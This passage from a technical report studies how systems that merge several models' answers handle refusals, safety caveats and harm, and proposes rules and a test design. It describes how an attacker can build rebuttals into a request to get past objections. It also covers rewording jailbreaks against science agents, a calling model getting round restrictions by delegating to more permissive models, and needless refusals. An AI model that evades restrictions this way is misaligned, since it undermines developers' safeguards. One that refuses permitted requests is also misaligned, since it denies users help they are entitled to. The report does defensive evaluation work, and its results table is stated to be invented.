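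The last column shows why severe harms justify a lower threshold. Count a needless refusal as 1 unit of harm and a harmful answer as *H* units. If *p* is the chance that the request is harmful, declining is better when p × H is greater than 1 − p. With two refusals, that happens once *H* exceeds 27. Helping with a petty prank may not be 27 times as bad as a needless refusal, but helping with a weapon that could kill thousands is far worse than that, so one refusal could be enough to justify declining. For the most extreme harms, the rule would require declining even if no candidate refused, which amounts to blocking the topic before any model answers.

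Needless refusals can cause harm, however. If the ibuprofen user gets no advice and takes the drug anyway, the refusal has contributed to an injury. A medical system may therefore need a higher threshold for refusing than a list of dangerous topics would suggest.

The calculation assumes that, among harmful requests and among harmless ones, each candidate refuses independently of the others. Repeated samples from one model can badly violate this assumption. The model in the earlier example always refuses 75% of harmful requests, always answers 15% and refuses the other 10% half the time. Suppose it also always refuses 5% of harmless requests, always answers 85% and refuses the other 10% half the time. Its average refusal rates are still 80% for harmful requests and 10% for harmless ones, but a mixed pool can now come only from the requests it refuses half the time, which make up 10% of each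 group. Three refusals in five therefore leave the chance of harm at 5%, not 57%, and even five refusals raise it only to 43%. A developer should measure how often each split occurs on known harmful and harmless requests instead of multiplying average rates.

### Veto, vote or reason

Under a veto, one refusal is enough to decline, while a vote requires more. Both ignore which model refused, although that can matter as much as the count. Suppose a request has a 5% chance of being harmful. A refusal from a cautious model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones raises that chance to 9%. A refusal from a permissive model that refuses 30% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones raises it to 61%, even though this model lets many more harmful requests through. A vote could therefore give more weight to the permissive model's refusals.

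Both rules also ignore the reason for a refusal. An aggregator can check whether a court case was overruled, however many candidates relied on it, and can determine that a concern about explosives doesn't apply to a balloon.

Weighing reasons makes the best use of the candidate responses, but it depends on the aggregator's judgment, and a bare refusal gives no reasons to weigh. An attacker could also include rebuttals to likely objections in the request. A combined rule seems most defensible. For a short list of severe harms, one refusal would stop the answer. For other requests, the system would weigh reasons where candidates give them and count refusals where they don't. This rule follows the first position where mistakes are irreversible and the second on ordinary requests. Consensus sampling would not need such a list, but it would sometimes abstain.

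### Caveats, extra detail and missing candidates

Since counting can't identify the caveats that matter, the aggregator has to judge each one by its content. It can check whether the warning is true, whether it applies to this user, and whether leaving it out could cause harm. The bleeding warning passes all three tests, even though only candidate B gives it. A pregnancy warning fails the second test if the user is a 70-year-old man.

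A ban on disclosing more than any single candidate does would be simple, but it would remove much of the benefit of fusion. It would even forbid an answer that joined B's warning to A's referral. A narrower rule would apply only to details that candidates withheld for safety reasons. However, it is often unclear from a partial answer whether the model withheld a detail deliberately or left it out.

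The system needs a rule for missing candidates because the reason a candidate is missing affects what can be inferred from its absence. Suppose two of five candidates answer, one refuses, a safety filter blocks the fourth, and the fifth times out. At the rates above, the chance of harm is 14% if the system treats the block as a refusal and ignores the timeout, but 2% if it ignores both. The 14% figure depends on the filter being as accurate as the models, which a developer would have to test.

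Telling users about a disagreement helps when they have to act on an unsettled question, but it can mislead them when one side is wrong. For example, a note that "AI models disagree about ibuprofen and blood thinners" would make well-established advice look doubtful.

### What existing behaviour documents offer

Some AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these could guide an aggregator where the developer has written no rule. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Many aggregators' instructions don't explicitly address mixed pools.

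The Model Spec's chain of command ranks the sources of a model's instructions, from OpenAI's fixed rules down through developers to users. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with an older one and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged. So the October 2025 rules are still a reasonable guide to how an aggregator should rank its inputs, though the wording of individual rules may have changed.

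In that version, OpenAI (2025) gave quoted text, tool outputs and a model's earlier replies no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information. Applied to merging, this means the aggregator has to judge the request itself rather than let a candidate's refusal or compliance decide whether to answer. OpenAI also told models never to refuse unless the chain of command requires it. This approach is closest to treating a refusal as a reason to weigh.

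The rule works best if the developer clearly marks the candidate responses as quoted material. If the developer pastes them into the instructions as plain text, the aggregator has to infer where the instructions end.

Several other rules in the 2025 version bear on the six questions:

- Models may translate, summarize or edit restricted content that the user supplied, but may not add dangerous details or fill in missing parts. OpenAI's reasoning was that the user already has the content. A user hasn't seen the candidates, so the exception shouldn't cover fusion. But OpenAI sometimes used "user" as shorthand for "user or developer", and a developer who pastes in the candidates could try to claim the exception.
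- Models should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. This supports keeping the bleeding warning. It is a default that a developer can override with an explicit instruction.
- If local law forces a model to omit something beyond OpenAI's own limits, the answer must name the type of information removed and the reason. A merged partial answer could follow the same practice.
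- Models should never ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This rules out one tempting way to settle a split pool.

OpenAI's examples also cover two of the failures that fusion can produce. In one, a reply declines to help with a bomb but then calculates the volume of explosives anyway. In another, a pamphlet for a terrorist group opens with a disclaimer. OpenAI marks both as violations, despite the refusal and the disclaimer. A third example counts against candidate A. When a user asks about a loose grip on a kitchen knife, OpenAI rejects a reply that only recommends professional guidance, with the comment "Refuses to be helpful".

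According to Mowshowitz, one addition in 2026 is that a model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This matters for tools like OpenRouter's, in which a model can consult a panel, because a calling model that would refuse a request shouldn't obtain the answer from more permissive panel members. The new version also bears on whether users learn of disagreement. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes its honesty value as including truthfulness about a model's uncertainty. A confident merged answer to a question that split the panel is hard to reconcile with that value.

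None of these rules mentions merged answers, so applying them to fusion requires inference. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, may need even more interpretation. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. That contrast doesn't settle whether the constitution covers merged answers, so a developer who uses Claude as an aggregator should check whether it does before relying on it.

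### How closely models follow written rules

A written rule helps only if the aggregator follows it. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against behaviour documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used a model to write 20 test prompts for each of 118 statements, and had other models judge whether the responses complied. When each company's model judged its own responses, compliance with the company's document was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The Anthropic document dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about later versions.

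OpenAI's newer models follow its Model Spec more often than GPT-4o does. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested the company's models on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the spec. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts were everyday, non-adversarial requests and didn't cover agents. An aggregator's task is probably harder because its prompt contains several conflicting answers.

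If an aggregator followed each of six clauses 87% of the time and its lapses were independent, it would follow all six on only 43% of requests. Lapses probably cluster, so the real figure may be higher. Still, ordinary software should handle whatever it can, such as counting refusals and recording blocks, and leave the aggregator only what requires judgment.

Ahmed and colleagues also found that a clause's wording can reward the wrong behaviour. An earlier version of the Model Spec asked for refusals of about one sentence that briefly apologised and said the model could not help. GPT models did well on this clause, while Claude models often failed it because they explained themselves at length. In a merging system, the short style removes the reasons an aggregator needs, though it may suit a chat with one model.

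A clause on imminent harm had a worse effect. It called for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges failed responses that gave potentially life-saving CPR instructions. A rule that every medical answer "must include a disclaimer" would have the same flaw in merging, because an aggregator could satisfy it with "ask a pharmacist" and omit the bleeding risk. The rule should instead name the danger the user has to know about.

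Examples can make a clause clearer. Guo and Wolfe wrote a short scoring guide for every prompt because the guides made grading more accurate, though in theory the Model Spec should be enough. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new Model Spec's examples for having obvious answers, which teach little about difficult cases. For an aggregator, the most useful examples would be split pools where reasonable people could disagree about the right result.

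### A sample specification

The following six clauses are this report's own untested proposal. Each is followed by its effect on the ibuprofen pool and the strongest objection to it.

1. *Before fusion, a separate step decides whether to answer. It receives the request and the refusals, but not the compliant answers.* This step would receive the ibuprofen question and candidate A, and should recognize an ordinary medical question. Objection: the answers are sometimes the best evidence that a request is harmless. An alarming question about a virus may need only textbook facts, and a step that can't see this will refuse too often.

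2. *For a published list of severe harms, one refusal is enough to decline. For other requests, the system declines if a stated reason for refusing holds up, or if most candidates refuse.* Painkillers aren't on the list, candidate A gives no reason that would justify withholding an answer, and only one of three candidates refuses, so the system answers. Objection: a veto on listed topics falls hardest on people with legitimate work in them, whom a single over-cautious candidate could block.

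3. *The merged answer keeps any warning that is true, applies to this user and could prevent serious harm, even if one candidate gives it. It also keeps the instruction that goes with the warning.* The answer therefore includes both the bleeding risk and the advice not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees. Objection: the aggregator has to know which warnings are true. If it misjudges, a single confused candidate can put a false warning into the answer, such as one against paracetamol, and steer the user away from the safer drug.

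4. *If a candidate withholds details for safety reasons, the merged answer gives no more dangerous detail than the most detailed single candidate. A safety check on the final text applies in every case.* Nothing in the ibuprofen pool triggers the limit, so the aggregator can freely combine B's warning with A's referral. Objection: the limit depends on the luck of the draw. One reckless candidate raises it for the whole pool, and the final check then has to do all the work.

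5. *A safety block counts as a refusal. A timeout or network fault counts as neither a refusal nor an answer, and the system tries that model again.* If a filter had blocked candidate A, the count would still be one refusal in three and the system would still answer. Objection: a crude filter may react to a single word, and this clause gives it the same weight as a model that considered the whole request.

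6. *If the candidates disagree on something that could change what the user does, and the aggregator can't settle it, the answer explains the disagreement. When the system declines a harmful request, it doesn't reveal how the candidates split.* Candidates B and C disagree about taking ibuprofen, but NHS advice settles the matter, so the user gets the warning without an account of the dispute. Objection: the aggregator decides what counts as settled. When it is confidently wrong, it hides the disagreement that could have alerted the user.

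## How can the handling of refusals and caveats be tested?

A developer can test a specification like this one by giving the aggregator the same request many times and changing only the candidates. A consistent change in the merged answers must then come from the candidates.

### Building the pools

For each request, the developer collects five plain answers and five refusals, using several models so that the refusals differ in wording. The first pool contains the five answers. Each later pool replaces one more answer with a refusal, until the last contains only refusals.

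Replacing answers with refusals also leaves fewer answers in the pool, which might change the result by itself. Researchers can check for this by running the aggregator on a smaller pool that leaves out the refusals. If it refuses as often after reading three answers as after reading the same three answers and two refusals, the refusals made no difference.

The developer should also vary how the refusals appear:

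- Their position. Khairi and colleagues' aggregator drew slightly more on the first two candidates, so a refusal should appear equally often in each place.
- Their reasons. Each refusal needs a bare version and a version that explains the concern. The categories that Zheng and colleagues gave their judge, which separate direct refusals, explained refusals and redirections, could help sort them.
- The names of the models. An aggregator that knows which company's model refused may give the refusal more or less weight.

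The requests should include harmful, borderline and harmless ones. With harmful requests alone, an aggregator that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The aggregator should also answer every request without a pool. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, used a similar baseline for agents that surround a language model with scientific tools and instructions. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to five agents and to the underlying models. Under an attack that keeps rewording the request, DrugAgent running on GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 58% of requests, and GPT-5.2 alone did so for 56%, so the agent made almost no difference. With GPT-5.5, the five agents gave harmful answers to between 38% and 60% of requests, compared with 2% for the model alone.

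Two further checks test the experiment itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The developer can do the same by running the all-answers pool twice and comparing the results. The developer can also instruct the aggregator to refuse whenever any candidate does. If the measured refusal rate doesn't rise sharply, something is wrong with the prompts or the labels.

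This design has 22 kinds of pool, plus the aggregator alone, when reasons and model names are each switched on and off. With 680 requests of each type, it produces about 47,000 merged answers, not counting the smaller control pools.

### Four measures

The refusal retention rate is the share of mixed pools whose merged answer is still a refusal. If *n_k* pools contain *k* refusing candidates, and the merged answer refuses in *r_k* of them, the rate is

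R(k) = r_k / n_k

For each *k* from 1 to N − 1, the developer calculates R(*k*), the fraction of pools in which the aggregator refuses when *k* of the N candidates are refusals. R(0) is how often the aggregator refuses when no candidate does.

The caveat retention rate is the share of the candidates' safety caveats that the merged answer keeps:

C = caveats kept in merged answers / distinct caveats in the candidates

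If three candidates give the same caveat, it counts once. The developer should report the rate separately for necessary and unnecessary caveats, and also by how many candidates include the caveat. To vary that number, the developer can take five answers that contain the same warning and delete it from some of them.

Over-refusal passed on is the increase in refusals of harmless requests when some candidates refuse:

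O(k) = R(k) − R(0), for harmless requests only

Harm beyond the worst candidate is the share of pools whose merged answer is more harmful than every candidate. If *h* is a harm score, it is

B = pools where h(merged answer) > highest h(candidate) / all pools

This measure needs pools of partial answers that leave out different details. It is also sensitive to scoring errors. The highest of five noisy scores is usually too high, which hides some cases, and an inflated score for a merged answer creates a false one. Scoring each text several times would reduce both problems, and a person should check the apparent cases by comparing the details in each text.

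The choice of comparison can reverse a result. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, an average of 22.7% of an agent's answers were harmful, compared with 26.7% for its underlying model. But over three tries, the agent gave at least one harmful answer to 40% of requests, compared with 36% for the model. A merged answer could also be more harmful than the average candidate but less harmful than the worst one, so a developer should report both comparisons.

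### An example with invented results

The numbers in this table are invented. The cautious candidates refuse in the first two columns of results. In the third they answer with a needed caveat, and in the fourth they give partial answers to harmful requests. Each figure comes from 680 requests.

| Cautious candidates out of five | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Needed caveat present | Harm beyond the worst candidate |
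|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregator alone | 80% | 4% | 50% | – |
| 0 | 55% | 1% | 22% | 2% |
| 1 | 58% | 1% | 41% | 2% |
| 2 | 66% | 3% | 68% | 2% |
| 3 | 82% | 12% | 88% | 1% |
| 4 | 93% | 38% | 95% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 85% | 99% | 14% |

On its own, this aggregator refuses 80% of harmful requests. After it reads five compliant answers, it refuses only 55%. The retention rate for a lone refusal is 58%, just 3 points higher, so the aggregator would have refused most of those requests anyway. Three candidates have to refuse before the system is as cautious as the aggregator on its own.

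On harmless requests, the aggregator passes on 11 points of over-refusal when three candidates are refusals and 37 points when four are. A majority vote would refuse every harmless request in both cases, so the aggregator does more than count refusals.

The aggregator gives the needed caveat half the time when it works alone, but only 22% of the time when all five candidates omit it. When one candidate includes it, the rate rises to 41%, which is still lower than when the aggregator works alone. A developer who saw this might have the aggregator list the risks before it reads the candidates.

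The share of merged answers that are more harmful than any candidate (last column) stays near 2% as long as at least one candidate gives a full harmful answer, and much of that could be noise in the scores. The share rises to 14% when all five candidates withhold something. A test that used only full answers and refusals would have missed this increase.

### Refusing and being harmless are different outcomes

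Each merged answer needs separate labels for refusal and harm. Lee and colleagues stress that neither rate can be calculated from the other. When they sent the chemistry requests without any attack, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the time on its own and 8.7% of the time inside DrugAgent. Harmful answers were rare in both cases, at 2.7% and 1.3%. At least 90% of DrugAgent's responses therefore neither contained a refusal the detector recognized nor counted as harmful.

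Responses that don't refuse may still be incomplete or technically wrong. A developer who measured only harm would conclude that DrugAgent was slightly safer than the model alone, while one who measured only refusals would find that it refused far less often. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to keep preventing harm as models improve.

Searching for stock phrases is a poor way to assign either label. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a phrase detector marked less than 1% of responses as unsafe. It missed most of the unsafe responses and most softly worded refusals.

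Responses that start to comply and then refuse seem to be rare in single models. Howard and colleagues found this pattern in only 4.3% of the refusals that their phrase list missed. Most of the others opened with deflection, pushback or unfamiliar wording. Fusion could make this pattern more common by joining one candidate's opening to another's ending.

Other responses warn and then comply. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) and Lee and Kondor count a disclaimer followed by the requested harmful content as compliance. This rule is right for harmful requests, but a warning followed by an answer is the best result for the ibuprofen question. The label should therefore describe what the response does, and whether that is a success should depend on the type of request.

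### Two, three or four labels

Most scoring problems come from partial answers. Lee and Kondor count an on-topic answer without usable specifics as a refusal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a five-level scale that counts an answer as harmful if it gives some relevant information, even with heavy caveats or incomplete instructions. A vague merged answer could therefore count as a retained refusal under the first scheme and a safety failure under the second.

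A choice between two labels, "refuse" and "comply", is the easiest to apply consistently. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two judge models agreed on this kind of distinction for 94.9% of responses, but gave the same score on a finer refusal scale for only 41.3%.

Larsen used three labels, with partial answers in the middle. The two judges in that study agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 responses, which sounds high. But both labelled most responses as refusals, so they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

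κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these figures, κ is 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled some responses as partial, and the other judge gave the same label to only 47% of them.

In Larsen's published counts, treating partial answers as compliance raises kappa to 0.72. Treating them as refusals lowers it to 0.55, although the judges then agree on 94% of responses. In this case, the judges were better at recognizing full refusal than full compliance.

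Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked models to predict their own refusals and used four labels: full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. When partial refusals counted as refusals, GPT-5.2 predicted its behaviour with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8% when only full refusals counted, while Llama's was 79.7%. GPT-5.2 often refused one thing and offered another, whereas Llama tended to refuse or comply outright.

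Four labels work best for a merging test because fusion can easily produce responses that partly refuse. The developer can then reduce the labels to two groups, refusals and non-refusals, and report the results both with partial refusals counted as refusals and with them counted as non-refusals. If an aggregator looks safe under only one of these definitions, it probably writes many partial refusals.

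### How far to trust the judges

Lin, Shen and colleagues built HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 responses to attempted jailbreaks with harm scores from human annotators. Their 2025 paper, *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, compares several judges with the human labels.

| Judge | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds of debate between judges | 0.73 |
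| Qwen3-14B, same system without debate | 0.57 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.35 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | −0.01 |

ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard are trained specifically to detect unsafe text, but LlamaGuard did no better than chance here. GPT-4o's score may be slightly too high because it was one of two models that helped select cases for a second human review. If both models made the same mistake as the first human reviewer, the case was less likely to be reviewed again.

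Lin and colleagues used a ten-point harm scale and reserved scores of 5 and 6 for uncertain cases, which they describe as the hardest to judge consistently. Many merged answers would get these scores because they mix cautious and compliant material.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often performed close to chance. Sometimes nearly all of them agreed and were wrong, so adding more judges isn't a reliable solution. But people labelled only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judge models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (kappa 0.74), but the comparison used only 80 examples.

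Judges may be weaker still on caveats. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them less reliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit harm such as violence. A developer could make the task easier by asking the judge a specific question, such as whether the answer tells the user that taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding. The developer should ask separately whether the answer says not to take ibuprofen without a doctor's agreement.

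People should label a sample from every type of pool, without knowing how many candidates refused. They should also label any response that the judge model declines to label. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the judge declined to label 34 of 800 responses. The author labelled them by hand and found that only three had complied with the harmful request, so counting the judge's refusals as evidence of harm would have been a mistake.

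### How many requests the test needs

Suppose an aggregator fails on 10% of requests in one condition and 15% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the number of requests in each condition must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15, this gives about 680 requests. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200 requests, and telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800. With 50 requests per condition, as in Lee and colleagues' study, the rate would have to rise from 10% to about 32% for the change to be detected this reliably. Some of their effects were far larger.

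The formula assumes that each condition uses different requests. A test that uses the same requests in every condition can often use fewer, because the results can be compared request by request. If only 10% of requests change outcome, with 7.5% getting worse and 2.5% getting better, about 310 requests are enough.

In the invented table, adding one refusal raised the number of refused harmful requests from 374 to 394. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes McNemar's test among its methods for comparing language models. The test uses only the requests whose outcome changed. If 30 changed to refusals and 10 changed to answers, a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. If 110 changed to refusals and 90 to answers, it would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

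Testing many kinds of pool also creates many chances for a false positive. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction for all 36 possible comparisons. A developer should choose the main comparison before running the test.

Running the same request again doesn't replace a new request. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of an average score into two parts. For *n* requests with *K* runs each, it is

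(variance between requests + variance within a request / K) / n

Running each request more times reduces only the second part, which is often small for refusals. In the earlier example of a model whose decision varies on 10% of harmful requests, the variance between requests is 0.135, and the variance within a request averages 0.025. Running 50 requests 14 times each produces 700 results, but estimates the refusal rate only as precisely as running 58 different requests once each.

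If the developer treated those 700 results as independent, the margin of error would be about three and a half times too small. The developer can correct this by grouping all runs and paraphrases of each request and calculating the margin from those groups. Repeated runs are still useful for finding requests that the aggregator handles inconsistently. Lowering the temperature to get steadier results is a bad substitute because, as Miller points out, it changes the behaviour being tested.

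### Where the requests could come from

Existing benchmarks contain enough harmful requests. Larsen combined two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, and had 876 requests after removing duplicates. Howard and colleagues' test set includes 1,350 prompts that a model should answer, but 1,000 of them come from the training portion of the WildJailbreak dataset, so some models may already have been trained on them.

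Borderline requests are harder to find, and their labels can be misleading. Gondil's set has 100 requests labelled "borderline", but models refused these only 0.3% of the time, compared with 57% for the 50 labelled "likely harmful". A developer should therefore choose borderline requests by measuring how often the candidate models refuse them.

HAJailBench could supply candidate responses as well as requests. It has about 111 responses for each harmful goal, from 11 model configurations, with human scores for harm. But it covers only 100 goals, far fewer than 680, and many responses answer disguised versions of the request, so they may look odd when paired with the plain version.

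None of these sets lists the warnings an answer must contain or the details that would make it dangerous. HealthBench's criteria, written by physicians, could provide some of the medical warnings. The developer would have to write the lists of dangerous details with experts in each subject and keep them private, because a complete list would itself be a harmful answer.
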